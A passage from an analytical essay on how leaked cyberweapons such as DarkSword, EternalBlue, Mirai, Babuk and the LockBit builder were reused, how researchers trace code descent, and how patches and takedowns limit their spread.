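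It is also uncertain where TA446 got the tool. Its copy matched the one the other Russian group had been using. Proofpoint thinks TA446 probably took it from GitHub, but the GitHub version was itself a copy of that group's, so TA446's copy would also match if one Russian service had privately given it to the other. The timing favours GitHub, because the other group had been using DarkSword since December, while TA446, which Proofpoint had never seen target Apple devices before, started within days of the leak. If the other group did supply the tool, the first documented misuse of the leaked copy came later, and the true delay for DarkSword is longer than three or four days.

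Security companies expected the leak to lead to much more than one email campaign. Matthias Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of iVerify, said the leaked exploits would "work out of the box" for people who knew nothing about iPhones. Lookout's *The Sword Has Been Drawn* (2026) predicted that even unskilled attackers would use the kit by following the instructions in its code. Allan Liska of Recorded Future told CyberScoop that the leak could "democratize" attacks that had been too expensive for anyone but states. These companies sell protection against such attacks, or intelligence about them, but later events could test their predictions.

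The best test comes from *What Is DarkSword?* (2026) by Censys, a company that maps what is running on the internet. It counts at least seven, and probably eight, unrelated operators of the leaked kit. On 30 July, about 130 days after the dump, Censys could see the kit on 27 servers and 180 websites and similar addresses. The most recently discovered operator, who appears to speak Chinese, was running more than 100 of them, mostly fake sign-in pages for Amazon's cloud service, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts* (Abdullahi, 2026), published in October, describes a fake order page for a new iPhone that tried the exploit on visitors with unpatched phones.

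The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of users. In April Censys had examined 100 addresses associated with the kit. Nearly half served none of its core files, and most of the 100 fell into two groups of nearly identical copies. Censys concluded that a single operator was running a few versions at scale. Its counts are also minimums, because it can label only the servers it recognises, and many servers last only days.

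The predictions were half right. New groups took up DarkSword within days and were still doing so months later, but after four months researchers could distinguish only seven or eight of them, far from everyone. The number of phones these groups broke into is unknown. Lookout wrote on 1 April that DarkSword campaigns had affected tens of thousands of devices, but did not separate the victims of the leaked copy from those of DarkSword's earlier owners.

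### Hacking Team and the CIA's files

Two older dumps show how much depends on what is in the files.

On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The data included emails, source code and working exploits, one of which used a zero-day vulnerability in Adobe's Flash Player, then installed on a very large share of the world's computers. By 7 July, two days later, criminals had added that exploit to several exploit kits, which are packages that other criminals rent to infect people who visit a website. Adobe did not release a patch until 8 July, so for a short period even careful users had none. At about the time of the patch, two Chinese espionage groups began sending emails that led to the exploit, according to the security company FireEye.

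Vault 7 is WikiLeaks' name for a collection of CIA files that it began publishing on 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers' major release. The first batch had more than 8,000 files, but WikiLeaks held back most of the attack code, so readers could learn what the CIA was able to do but could not simply run its tools. No wave of infections like DoublePulsar's followed, and no well-known attack from those months has been traced to the files.

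The documents still contained useful hints. Cisco used them to find a serious vulnerability in more than 300 models of its network switches, and announced the flaw ten days after the documents were published. An independent researcher used the same hints to write a working exploit, published about a month after the documents came out. An attacker with enough skill and patience could have done the same.

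In November 2017, WikiLeaks published the source code for Hive, a CIA program that manages communication with computers the agency has already broken into. As far as is known, researchers first found an altered copy outside the CIA in October 2022, when the Chinese team 360 Netlab caught one. Hive can't break into computers by itself, so it offered little to thieves who already had other ways to control hacked computers.

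### The delays compared

| Leak | Published | First known misuse by someone new | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | 5 July 2015 | Criminal exploit kits, by 7 July | 2 days | Espionage emails within days |
| CIA documents (Vault 7) | 7 March 2017 | None established in the first months | – | A researcher's exploit after about a month |
| NSA tools, including EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | DoublePulsar infections, by 18 to 21 April | 4 to 7 days | WannaCry at 28 days, NotPetya at 74 |
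| CIA's Hive source code | 9 November 2017 | Altered copy found in October 2022 | Nearly 5 years | – |
| DarkSword | About 22 or 23 March 2026 | TA446's emails, 26 March | 3 to 4 days | At least seven operators by about day 130 |

The dates in the table are most reliable where misuse was easy to notice. Anyone could scan the internet for DoublePulsar, and Proofpoint was already watching TA446. The five-year gap for Hive may include several years of use that no one detected.

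The table shows that a week is enough time to put leaked attack code to use, because this has happened at least three times, with different tools and different attackers. It does not show how often this happens, because these leaks were recorded for being spectacular. The 2026 case was slightly faster than the one in 2017 and slightly slower than the one in 2015, but three cases over eleven years are too few to reveal a trend. Openly released AI attack scaffolds are a different sort of tool, but they have exact publication dates and can add to the comparison.

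### Why some leaks take days and others months

The clearest pattern in the table is that code that runs as published is used sooner than material that someone has to finish first. All three leaks that were put to use quickly contained exploits that professionals had built for other people to operate. The CIA documents described attacks but did not include the code for them, and a capable researcher needed about a month to turn one description into an exploit.

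Leaked code does not have to work well to be useful to criminals. *Three lessons from DarkSword* (Pazukhin and Avraham, 2026), by two researchers at the device-management company Jamf, reports that the leaked kit succeeded in less than half of their tests, while the spyware industry expects 90 percent or more. The researchers acknowledge that a more reliable version may exist. A thief who lures thousands of people to a fake sign-in page can tolerate a failure rate above 50 percent, which would be a serious defect for a surveillance company with one chance at one careful target.

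Running a tool and maintaining one take different skills. Pazukhin and Avraham found that the kit supports 28 device models and 156 versions of Apple's firmware, each with its own details, so they expect that its developers had to buy and test hundreds of phones. A newcomer gets the results of that work for free but can't easily continue it. Censys's April comparison fits this. The parts of DarkSword that steal data were the same on every site that served them, and most of the variation was in the parts that handle different versions of iOS. This is probably why low skill becomes an obstacle only after the first week, once people update their phones.

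The speed also depends on how many targets are exposed and how an attacker reaches them. iVerify (2026) estimated that up to 270 million phones were running the iOS versions that DarkSword attacks. Below0Day found only about 5.5 million computers that exposed the Windows file-sharing service to the internet, and many of those had the patch. Yet DoublePulsar was on hundreds of thousands of machines within two weeks, and there is no sign that the leaked DarkSword spread so fast. An attacker could reach the Windows computers without their owners doing anything, but attackers using DarkSword had to persuade each victim to open a web page, which means building sites, sending emails and starting again whenever someone blocks them. The number of vulnerable devices, the figure most headlines about leaks give, is therefore a poor guide to how many will be attacked in the first weeks.

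The Shadow Brokers' dump allows a cleaner comparison because all of its exploits, which targeted a range of software, came out on the same day with the same publicity. DoublePulsar's spread, WannaCry, EternalRocks and NotPetya all relied on the few that attacked Windows file sharing, a service that is often on by default. Publicity and the NSA's fame cannot explain why attackers favored these exploits, since the others had both.

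The fastest attackers could strike within days only because they had already worked out what to do once they were in, and the leak supplied the one component that was missing or out of date. Exploit kits in 2015 were an established rental business whose operators regularly added new exploits, so they only had to add Hacking Team's. AES-NI's makers had a ransomware program and a way to collect payment two months before the dump. TA446 already controlled hacked email accounts it could send from and had long experience writing convincing invitations, and DarkSword came with a program for collecting data from the phone.

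The attackers who moved quickly could all benefit immediately from a new way to break into systems, though the benefit was not always money. TA446 wanted intelligence, and whoever ordered NotPetya apparently wanted destruction.

NotPetya took longest of the 2017 attacks, although its makers were among the most capable people to use the leaked tools. They also had to break into a software company and tamper with its updates, which they could not do with EternalBlue. They may have spent much of the 74 days between the leak and the attack on this work, or on waiting for a date that suited them. They may also have started the work before the Shadow Brokers published anything, in which case the delay is almost no evidence of how hard the exploit was to use.

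## How leaked source code is changed and reused

Many people who picked up DarkSword could run it, but few could have adapted it to newer phones. Source code makes such changes much easier, because someone who has only the finished program must reverse-engineer it first, which is slow even for experts. A builder allows fewer changes, but it lets users give the malware a new name and ransom demand.

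The source code of Zeus, a program that steals online banking details, leaked in 2011. In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) counted 61,752 lines in it and used a standard formula to estimate from its length how much work it took to develop. The formula gives a development time of 18.1 months, which corresponds to about 180 person-months, or ten programmers working for a year and a half. The formula is meant for legitimate software, and Calleja and colleagues use it to compare programs with each other, not to measure the work behind any one of them. But even if Zeus took only a fifth of the estimated work, anyone who downloaded the source got three years of a programmer's work for free.

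### What new owners change

The longest record of such changes concerns Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers and joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. The operator can then knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from all of them, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Mirai's author, a criminal, openly released the source code on 30 September 2016, so strictly speaking, it was not a leak. On 21 October, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to direct visitors to them.

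Some later owners gave the code a new payload. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that makes hijacked devices relay other people's traffic, which hides where the traffic comes from. Fortinet (2026), the security company that discovered the botnet, found that its makers had kept Mirai's DDoS engine and added a lot of their own code. The thieves who used Coruna also kept the code that breaks into iPhones and attached a new payload.

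Attackers have also adapted Mirai's published source code to reach new targets. In November 2016, someone added a way into home routers that the published version lacked, and the resulting attack caused an outage at the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom. To keep old malware useful, attackers also update it to exploit newly found weaknesses. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026, ten years after the source code came out, operators of a Mirai botnet were trying to exploit PHP2Shell, a new vulnerability in the software behind many websites. Nobody had confirmed a successful break-in by then.

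Attackers combined Mirai's leaked code with other malware within months. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) found that Persirai, which attacked internet cameras in April 2017, reused Mirai's code for finding devices. By August 2017, someone had added the same code to Bashlite, an older botnet program whose source had also leaked.

The best-documented example of packaging source code for sale is a line of programs descended from Bashlite. *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* (Jeon, Kim and Lim, 2025) follows one developer who published the source of a bot called Demon in 2018 and turned it into a product named Rebirth. By July 2022 he was selling attack subscriptions to people who didn't need to handle the code, and that November he announced that he was selling all the source code. A former partner started a rival service and gathered more than 500 users. In January 2025 Jeon and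 colleagues caught a new copy of the program, whose control server displayed an error page in Chinese, and they conclude that an unrelated attacker had taken over the code. The error page alone is weak evidence, because a server's language is a poor guide to who rents it, but the earlier sale of the source makes the conclusion plausible.

Derivatives of leaked code can also leak. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, August 2026) describes an unprotected server that held the source code of Moobot, a Mirai variant.

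### Babuk, Conti and LockBit

*From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* (2025) reports that a member of the Babuk ransomware gang published its source code on a Russian forum in September 2021 and said that he had advanced cancer. The leak included a version for ESXi, which runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. An attacker who locks one such machine can stop a large part of a company.

Few criminals seem to have used the leaked Babuk code at first. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* reports little sign of adoption until early 2022, and then ten ransomware families with ESXi versions based on Babuk between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Cybercrime researchers mostly watch Windows, so they may have missed earlier cases. Demand probably mattered too. Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne told SC Magazine that a destructive campaign against ESXi servers in early 2023 had shown other criminals the value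 of such attacks. If so, most of the code's users didn't want it until more than a year after it became available.

SentinelOne thinks that Conti, one of the best organised ransomware gangs, may have used the leaked Babuk code to repair its own ESXi tool. Conti's leaked chats from early 2021 show that its developers had trouble getting the tool to work. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and an earlier prototype closely resembles Babuk's code. Conti's own Windows source code also leaked in 2022. Programs derived from Conti's code are difficult to count, partly because a program that resembles its ESXi tool may have got the shared parts from Babuk.

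According to RH-ISAC's *LockBit 3.0 Builder Code Leak Technical Analysis*, one of the LockBit gang's developers leaked its builder on 21 September 2022. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* describes a break-in soon afterwards in which a previously unknown group calling itself the National Hazard Agency used the builder. SC Magazine's *LockBit code leak sparks wave of RaaS attacks* reports that the group demanded $3 million and that Bl00dy, Buhti and GetLucky also used the builder.

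LockBit's leaked builder was reused faster than Babuk's leaked source code. This fits the pattern of the leaked exploits, since the builder produced ready-to-use ransomware and Babuk's source did not. But weaker early demand for ESXi ransomware could also explain the difference, and two cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

### How researchers prove descent

Criminals rarely say where their code came from, so researchers have to infer it. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues took pieces of text from Mirai's published source and searched for files containing any of them, finding 1,028 distinct samples. This method catches near-copies well but misses versions whose programmers rewrote all of that text, so the study probably undercounts the most heavily modified descendants.

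SentinelOne also began with a distinctive phrase, but its researchers then built a working program from Babuk's leaked source and compared each suspected derivative with it. They ruled out the ransomware used in the early 2023 ESXi campaign, which others had attributed to Babuk, because the two programs share little besides a publicly available encryption component. Another suspected derivative, a tool linked to the REvil gang, already had a mature version in use in June 2021, three months before the leak. SentinelOne suggests that Babuk and REvil may have hired the same developer, or that the code had circulated privately, so similar code does not prove that anyone used the public leak.

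Shared mistakes can be better evidence of copied code than shared features, because two programmers may need the same feature but are unlikely to make the same set of errors. In *MASCOT* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues collected the source code of 6,032 pieces of Windows malware. Of the 20 programs that reused the most code from MyDoom, a 2004 worm, 13 contained a programming flaw found in only 7 percent of the collection's programs in the same languages.

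Automatic code comparison can report false matches and miss reused code. One tool that Calleja and colleagues tried reported 7,655 matching passages, of which 87 percent were false alarms. They also compared Zeus with KINS, a banking program already known to be related to it, and found 37 shared passages averaging 57 lines. These total about 2,100 lines, little more than 2 percent of KINS. Such tools detect only passages that have kept their form, so they can miss reworked code.

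| Code | What researchers counted | Number | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Passages shared with KINS | 37 | Matching source code |
| Mirai | Samples, to early 2017 | 1,028 | Text from the published source |
| Mirai | Separate control networks, to early 2017 | 33 | Samples as above, grouped by shared servers and domain names |
| Babuk | ESXi ransomware families, mid-2022 to mid-2023 | 10 | Comparison with a program made from the leaked source |
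| LockBit 3.0 builder | Samples out of 396 examined | 312 | Dates inside the files |

The figure of 312 LockBit samples comes from Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*, which summarises Kaspersky's work. The other 84 samples came from builders that the gang itself may have used.

None of these figures is a count of people. Many samples can belong to one variant, and *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) groups samples into variants by the settings and password lists inside each file. According to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), Griffioen and Doerr studied 39 variants in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*. Even a count of variants overstates the number of attackers. SecurityWeek reported Fortinet's finding that a single author created four of the named variants, Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni.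 Different groups can also use the same name. Allender and Sirokova (2025), of the security company Rapid7, describe two groups promoting attacks as "Babuk Locker 2.0", but anyone can use a famous gang's name without using its code.

### How much skill the changes took

Most of the documented changes needed little skill. Kaspersky found that many of the LockBit samples used the builder's default settings with few or no changes, and suggested that their makers were in a hurry or lazy. The ransom note was often the clearest sign of a new owner. In 77 of the 396 samples, the note did not mention LockBit. This is only a rough guide to how many samples outsiders made, because an outsider could also have kept the LockBit name to frighten victims.

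People who reused Mirai's leaked source code mostly edited its list of usernames and passwords. Mirai gets into devices by trying passwords that their owners never changed, and Antonakakis and colleagues saw 48 new sets of usernames and passwords between November 2016 and February 2017. Adding the factory password for another brand of camera only requires searching its manual, but it can bring in a large number of new victims. The skill a change requires is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

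SentinelOne found that groups with fewer resources were less likely to change Babuk's leaked code much. Conti moved parts of it into its own program, which requires a good understanding of the code. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targeting ESXi Devices* describes another group that modified the code to suit its purposes and used its version in several attacks.

People who copy code without understanding it also copy its faults. The security company Calif found two faults in ransomware made with the leaked LockBit builder, one of them in the encryption. People may also remove a feature because they cannot make it work. The 2025 copy of Rebirth could not spread by itself, and Jeon and colleagues can't tell whether its owner wanted tighter control or lacked the expertise.

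Other programs have changed so much that they have become something new. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, measured two of Mirai's most popular descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and concluded that they were fundamentally distinct botnets. Such cases may be more common than the famous leaks suggest. Li and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT-Android*, collected the source code of 1,093 pieces of Android malware from GitHub. Forks of other projects made up 28 percent of this collection and 12 percent of their Windows collection, after they excluded forks that had changed only a description, a name or a setting. The remaining forks are copies to which someone had added working features. The collections include only programs that people chose to put on GitHub, and they don't show whether anybody used those programs in attacks.

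### How many derivatives did any harm

Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the sizes of the different Mirai botnets from the lookups that infected devices make to find the addresses of their control servers. The network that attacked Dyn peaked at 61,440 lookups in a day from customers of one large American internet provider. The original botnet peaked at 58,335, a third network, which attacked a Liberian telephone company, at 36,378, and the fourth largest at only 9,657. Of the 33 networks, two newcomers became comparable in size to the original, and the rest were much smaller. Data from other countries might give a different ranking, since over 40 percent of the early infections were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

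Changing the code did little to determine which Mirai networks succeeded. The network that attacked Dyn was the largest, though its code showed no changes over time, while another whose owner kept adding passwords ranked 19th. The operators were competing for the same badly protected devices, and an infected device shut out rival programs, so infecting devices early may have mattered more than improving the software. Some operators also attacked each other. Of the 484 control servers that the researchers watched, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

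Some small botnets did harm. "Understanding the Mirai Botnet" records 15,194 attacks and connects the servers that ordered them to 24 of the 33 networks it identified. Many of the targets were game servers, which a small botnet can easily overwhelm. The attack on Dyn may have involved more than Mirai, since only 71 percent of a sample of the attacking addresses had shown signs of Mirai infection, compared with 96 percent in two earlier attacks.

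There is less data on Babuk. *From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* counts more than 42 attacks by Babuk and its derivatives. That would average about four each for the original gang and the ten families that SentinelOne identified. Many ransomware victims pay quietly, so the true total is surely higher, but nothing suggests that any of the smaller families became a major gang. The leak also allowed researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*, and *From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* reuses Babuk's encryption in a tool for securely deleting files.

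### New attackers or old ones with less work to do

Delamotte says that Babuk's leaked code lets "actors of all skill levels" attack ESXi servers. This is the usual warning about leaks, that they enable attacks by people who otherwise could not attack anyone. The opposing view is that leaks mostly save existing criminals some work.

The evidence on ransomware better supports the view that leaked code strengthens existing criminals than the view that it creates new ones. Conti was an established gang with a broken tool. Play already had ransomware for Windows, and Babuk's leaked code gave it its first Linux version known to SentinelOne. Ransom House announced itself in 2021 as a group that stole data without encrypting it, and later adopted a Babuk-based program to encrypt it. The leak gave these groups an ability they had lacked, rather than only saving them work, and probably made all of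 them more dangerous.

The groups using new names may include experienced criminals. The National Hazard Agency was unknown before the LockBit leak, but Kaspersky noticed that its methods resembled those of the leading ransomware groups. Experienced criminals had a financial reason to start again under another name. LockBit rented its software to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept up to 80 percent of each ransom, but an affiliate with the leaked builder could keep all of it. If the National Hazard Agency's members were former affiliates, that would explain the resemblance, but no one has shown that they were.

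A beginner who has a builder still has most of the job to do. *Inside LockBit* (2025) draws on a later leak of the gang's management system, including 51 negotiations with victims, to reconstruct a routine for bargaining, collecting payment and laundering the money. The builder provides none of that, nor a way into a company's network. In an attack described in Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware*, the attacker had obtained an administrator's password before making a version of the ransomware for that victim.

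Botnets are different, and the usual warning about leaked code is largely right for them. Mirai's source contained nearly everything an operator needed, including the parts that find devices, break into them and direct the attacks. Jeon and colleagues describe online communities that add instructions for setting up the control servers and lists of vulnerable devices. Someone with few skills can start with these materials and does not have to negotiate with anybody. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the number of competing botnets rose quickly after the source became public, and Griffioen and Doerr attribute much of the growth in such botnets to its publication.

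Even for Mirai, the evidence that the leak brought in new attackers is incomplete. The researchers could not tie each network to a separate person, and some of the apparent newcomers may have run Bashlite before. *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs family trees from a very large collection of malware for IoT devices and reports code reuse throughout, so a beginner in 2016 had other programs to start from. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what the same people were doing before the leak, which usually becomes known only when police arrest them.

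Who benefits from a leak depends on how much of an attack the leaked software carries out. A leak can produce new attackers when the software does nearly the whole job, but if it does only one step, it mainly helps people who can already do the others.

### AI models and old code

Changing source code has always required someone who can program, and AI models can now do much of that work. The best evidence that malware authors use them this way comes from *MASCOT-Android*. Li and colleagues ran two detectors of AI-written text over the Android collection and mapped which programs had copied from which. Few programs had very strong traces of AI, but a substantial number had moderate traces. They infer that models were helping people refine existing malware more often than writing whole new programs. In one example, one person extended someone else's program for tracking a phone's location,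 a second person extended it further, and the newest version, from 2024, showed traces of AI.

The detectors are too unreliable to support much more than that. They flagged some programs from before 2018, when no AI model could have helped write them, and Li and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any single program. The collection ends in January 2025, so it contains nothing made with the far more capable coding agents of the past two years.

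A criminal who could not program used to need a leaked builder to customise malware, but may now need only the source code and an AI model that will make the changes. This would matter most for leaks like Mirai's, where programming skill was the main thing a beginner lacked. A beginner using leaked ransomware would still need a victim's password and a way to launder the money.

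## What stops a leak from spreading: patches, takedowns and age

A patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Takedowns and age also slow a leak's spread. Takedowns remove copies of the leaked software from the places where people look for it, and as the software ages, it becomes worse than other tools its users could get.

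### The NSA's warning to Microsoft

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. Early versions often crashed the computers they attacked, so the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft. A former employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

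The agency kept the secret until the Shadow Brokers published their first tools in August 2016. By then the exploits' intelligence value had "degraded", a former senior official told the Post, and the Obama administration decided to alert the companies whose products the exploits targeted. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was* (2017) objects that the NSA weighed disclosure only when it could no longer prevent the release. The agency waited because telling Microsoft in 2014 would have meant giving up a working tool. After the theft, it was likely to lose the tool anyway.

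In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised the Windows tools for sale. Microsoft then cancelled its regular February patches, which it had never done before, citing a last-minute problem. It released the fix on 14 March, 31 days before the group published EternalBlue. Microsoft would not confirm who had reported the flaw, and the date of the NSA's warning is not public. The Washington Post's account of the warning therefore depends on anonymous officials, though the timing supports it.

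The warning made a large difference. Several of the tools published in August 2016 exploited firewall flaws for which no patch existed, according to The Washington Post's *NSA exploitation of software flaws poses risk* (2016), so even careful companies had nothing to install. After the April 2017 leak, Microsoft announced within a day that it had already fixed the flaws, as Fortune (2017) reported. emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* discusses what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published in 2014. They claimed to have taken the Windows exploits from a disk dating from 2013, so an earlier release may have been possible. Microsoft would then have had no patch ready, and the US military would have been using software it had not yet upgraded.

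Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA had done its part by informing Microsoft, but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. By March, staying quiet offered little protection because the Shadow Brokers already had the exploit and were trying to sell it, though a prominent warning could have drawn more criminals to the flaw. The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to ‘Wanna Cry’* reports that within a week of the attack, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to write the government's process for disclosing such flaws into law.

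### How long vulnerable machines remain

Many companies had neglected to install the update, according to BitSight's *A Growing Risk Ignored Critical Updates*. Windows 7 accounted for 67 percent of the 160,000 WannaCry infections in BitSight data reported by The Express Tribune, though fewer than half of Windows users had that version. Microsoft found that WannaCry's exploit code worked only against unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems.

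WannaCry and NotPetya gave Microsoft's patch more publicity than almost any other patch has had, yet many people still did not install it. In July 2017 a free scanning program found that one in nine of the computers it checked was vulnerable, according to Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host*. People chose to run the scanner on their own networks, so the figure may not represent the world's computers. One network of almost 10,000 machines had only two vulnerable ones, but even those could have let an intruder in.

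Attacks also kept increasing after the patch came out. Shaikh reports in *What Happens When Exploits Discovered by the Best of the Best* that the security company Kaspersky blocked more than five million attempts to use the Shadow Brokers' exploits in the second quarter of 2017, 82 percent of them in the last 30 days. Those 30 days began about eleven weeks after the patch. Worms attack automatically, so the number of attackers may not have grown as fast as the number of attacks.

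The later figures are easy to misread because they count different things.

| Date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Internet-connected devices described as vulnerable | 1 million to 1.7 million |
| Spring 2020 | Servers running the old file-sharing protocol | 1,414,436 |
| Spring 2020 | Machines that a scan found vulnerable | 6,844 |
| July 2022 | Machines that a scan found vulnerable | 5,565 |

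*Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) quotes a news report that gives the 2019 range. Both 2020 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Parting Shots (Q2 2020 Issue)* (2020). The number of vulnerable machines is very unlikely to have fallen from a million to 7,000 in a year, so the 2019 report probably counted computers that ran the old protocol, including many that had the patch.

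The last two rows are comparable because both come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They show a 19 percent fall in about two years. At that rate, the number would take roughly seven years to halve. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, warns that some of the 5,565 are certainly decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but that even if half were, thousands of real machines would remain. Shodan covers only devices exposed directly to the internet and misses those inside company networks, where a worm can do most of its damage.

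Machines often stay unpatched for reasons other than carelessness. Armis (2019) found high rates of old Windows versions in health care, manufacturing and retail. Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* gives the example of medical equipment, which is expensive to replace and hard to update. Patching therefore tends to be fast at first, as people who can easily update their machines do so, and then very slow.

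### Apple's fix for people who had refused an update

In stages beginning in late 2025, Apple had patched the vulnerabilities that DarkSword exploits. But TidBITS's *DarkSword Exploit Threatens iPhones Still Running iOS 18* (2026) explained that owners of most recent iPhones could get all the patches only by moving from iOS 18 to iOS 26. Many had put this off because they disliked its new Liquid Glass design. Some were also wary of its AI features, Rocky Cole of iVerify told CyberScoop. Their other option was Lockdown Mode, a setting that blocks these attacks but also most message attachments and some web functions.

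On 1 April 2026 Apple relented and made iOS 18.7.7, released a week earlier, available to phones as new as the iPhone 16, according to its *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026). Apple does not normally patch an old version of iOS on phones that can run the new one, as MacRumors reported in *Apple to Issue Rare iOS 18 Software Update for DarkSword Exploit* (2026). Phones with automatic updates turned on would install it by themselves, so the fix could reach people who had never heard of DarkSword. Apple also began showing warnings on the lock screens of phones with older software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat*.

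Apple's figures showed 24 percent of iPhones still on iOS 18 in March, but DarkSword could attack only some versions of it. TechRepublic's *New Apple Hack* reports estimates that between 14.2 and 17.3 percent of all iPhones, or 221 to 270 million devices, were vulnerable. Those numbers imply about 1.56 billion iPhones in use, and 24 percent of that would be around 375 million. The share on iOS 18 therefore overstated the number at risk by roughly 105 to 155 million phones. All these estimates date from before 1 April, so they cannot show how many phones the wider release protected.

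The change came nine or ten days after DarkSword appeared on GitHub, and TA446 sent its emails in between. Apple says that the fixes "first shipped in 2025", so writing them did not cause the delay. The company had preferred to move people to iOS 26, which it still recommends as the more secure version. This policy is normally reasonable, but it ties security to a redesign that a large minority did not want, and the leak made that much more dangerous.

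### Users multiplied by targets

A simple model shows how attacks can keep rising while people install patches. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that activity is proportional to the number of people using a leaked exploit times the number of vulnerable targets. Users double every 10 days until there are 64 times as many as at the start. Targets halve every 30 days. If *t* is the number of days since the leak, then up to day 60

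activity = 2^(*t*/10) × 2^(−*t*/30) = 2^(*t*/15)

so activity doubles every 15 days. On day 60 the number of users stops growing, and from then on activity halves every 30 days along with the targets.

| Day | Users | Targets | Activity | Activity without patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 | 64 | 1/4 | 16 | 64 |
| 90 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 64 |
| 120 | 64 | 1/16 | 4 | 64 |
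| 180 | 64 | 1/64 | 1 | 64 |

In this example, attacks peak when three quarters of the targets are already safe. An administrator who saw attacks rise for two months might conclude that patching was failing, but without patching, attacks would have risen to four times that peak and stayed there.

The result depends heavily on how fast people patch. If the number of targets halves every 45 days instead of every 30, activity peaks at about 25 times its starting level and returns to that level on day 270. The model also assumes that patching continues at a constant pace, which the EternalBlue counts contradict. If 5 percent of the targets never get the patch, activity settles at 3.2 times its starting level.

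Real users differ from those in the model in important ways. One competent group with a worm can do more harm than a thousand amateurs, and attackers may lose interest when targets become scarce. The model's user growth is also probably too fast for a tool like DarkSword, since Censys could distinguish only seven or eight operators after four months.

### What a takedown can achieve

Under its policy on malware and exploits, GitHub may put material behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it if attackers are using the site to deliver an attack. GitHub describes these restrictions as temporary where feasible, and does not present them as an effort to remove every copy permanently.

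Deleting every copy of a leaked file is rarely possible. Other GitHub users may already have forked the repository, and people who downloaded the files still have them. Matthias Frielingsdorf of iVerify said of the DarkSword leak, "I don't think that can be contained anymore", according to 9to5Mac's *DarkSword exploit, which affects outdated versions of iOS, leaks on GitHub*. He estimated that anyone could put the files on a new server within minutes or hours. Removing them from GitHub also would not have removed them from the hacked websites they came from.

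A takedown can still slow a leak's spread. People who would have tried the tool because it was easy to find may not bother to look for it elsewhere, or may not trust a copy from a stranger. Companies and researchers also learn from a takedown that using the software could get them into legal trouble, though that risk does little to deter criminals.

In the model, a takedown that held back every new user for ten days would lower the peak from 16 to about 13. One that doubled the time users take to multiply, from 10 days to 20, would lower it to 4, because most targets would have the patch before the users arrived. Without patching, neither takedown would lower the peak, and users would still reach 64 times their starting number, only later. Delay therefore helps mostly by giving defenders time to patch.

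The main argument against takedowns is that they hinder researchers more than attackers. In March 2021, GitHub removed code demonstrating how to exploit ProxyLogon, a set of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The security company Tenable argues in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped researchers from studying the exploit and working out how to detect it, while widespread attacks continued. Researchers tend to comply with takedowns, and the attackers already had their own exploits.

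But other attackers did not, and a working exploit would have helped them most while many servers were still unpatched. Tenable's argument is strongest for code that criminals already have and defenders do not, and weaker for a finished tool in its first days, particularly if security companies can get copies privately. A temporary restriction fits that case better than permanent removal, because it becomes less necessary as people install the patch.

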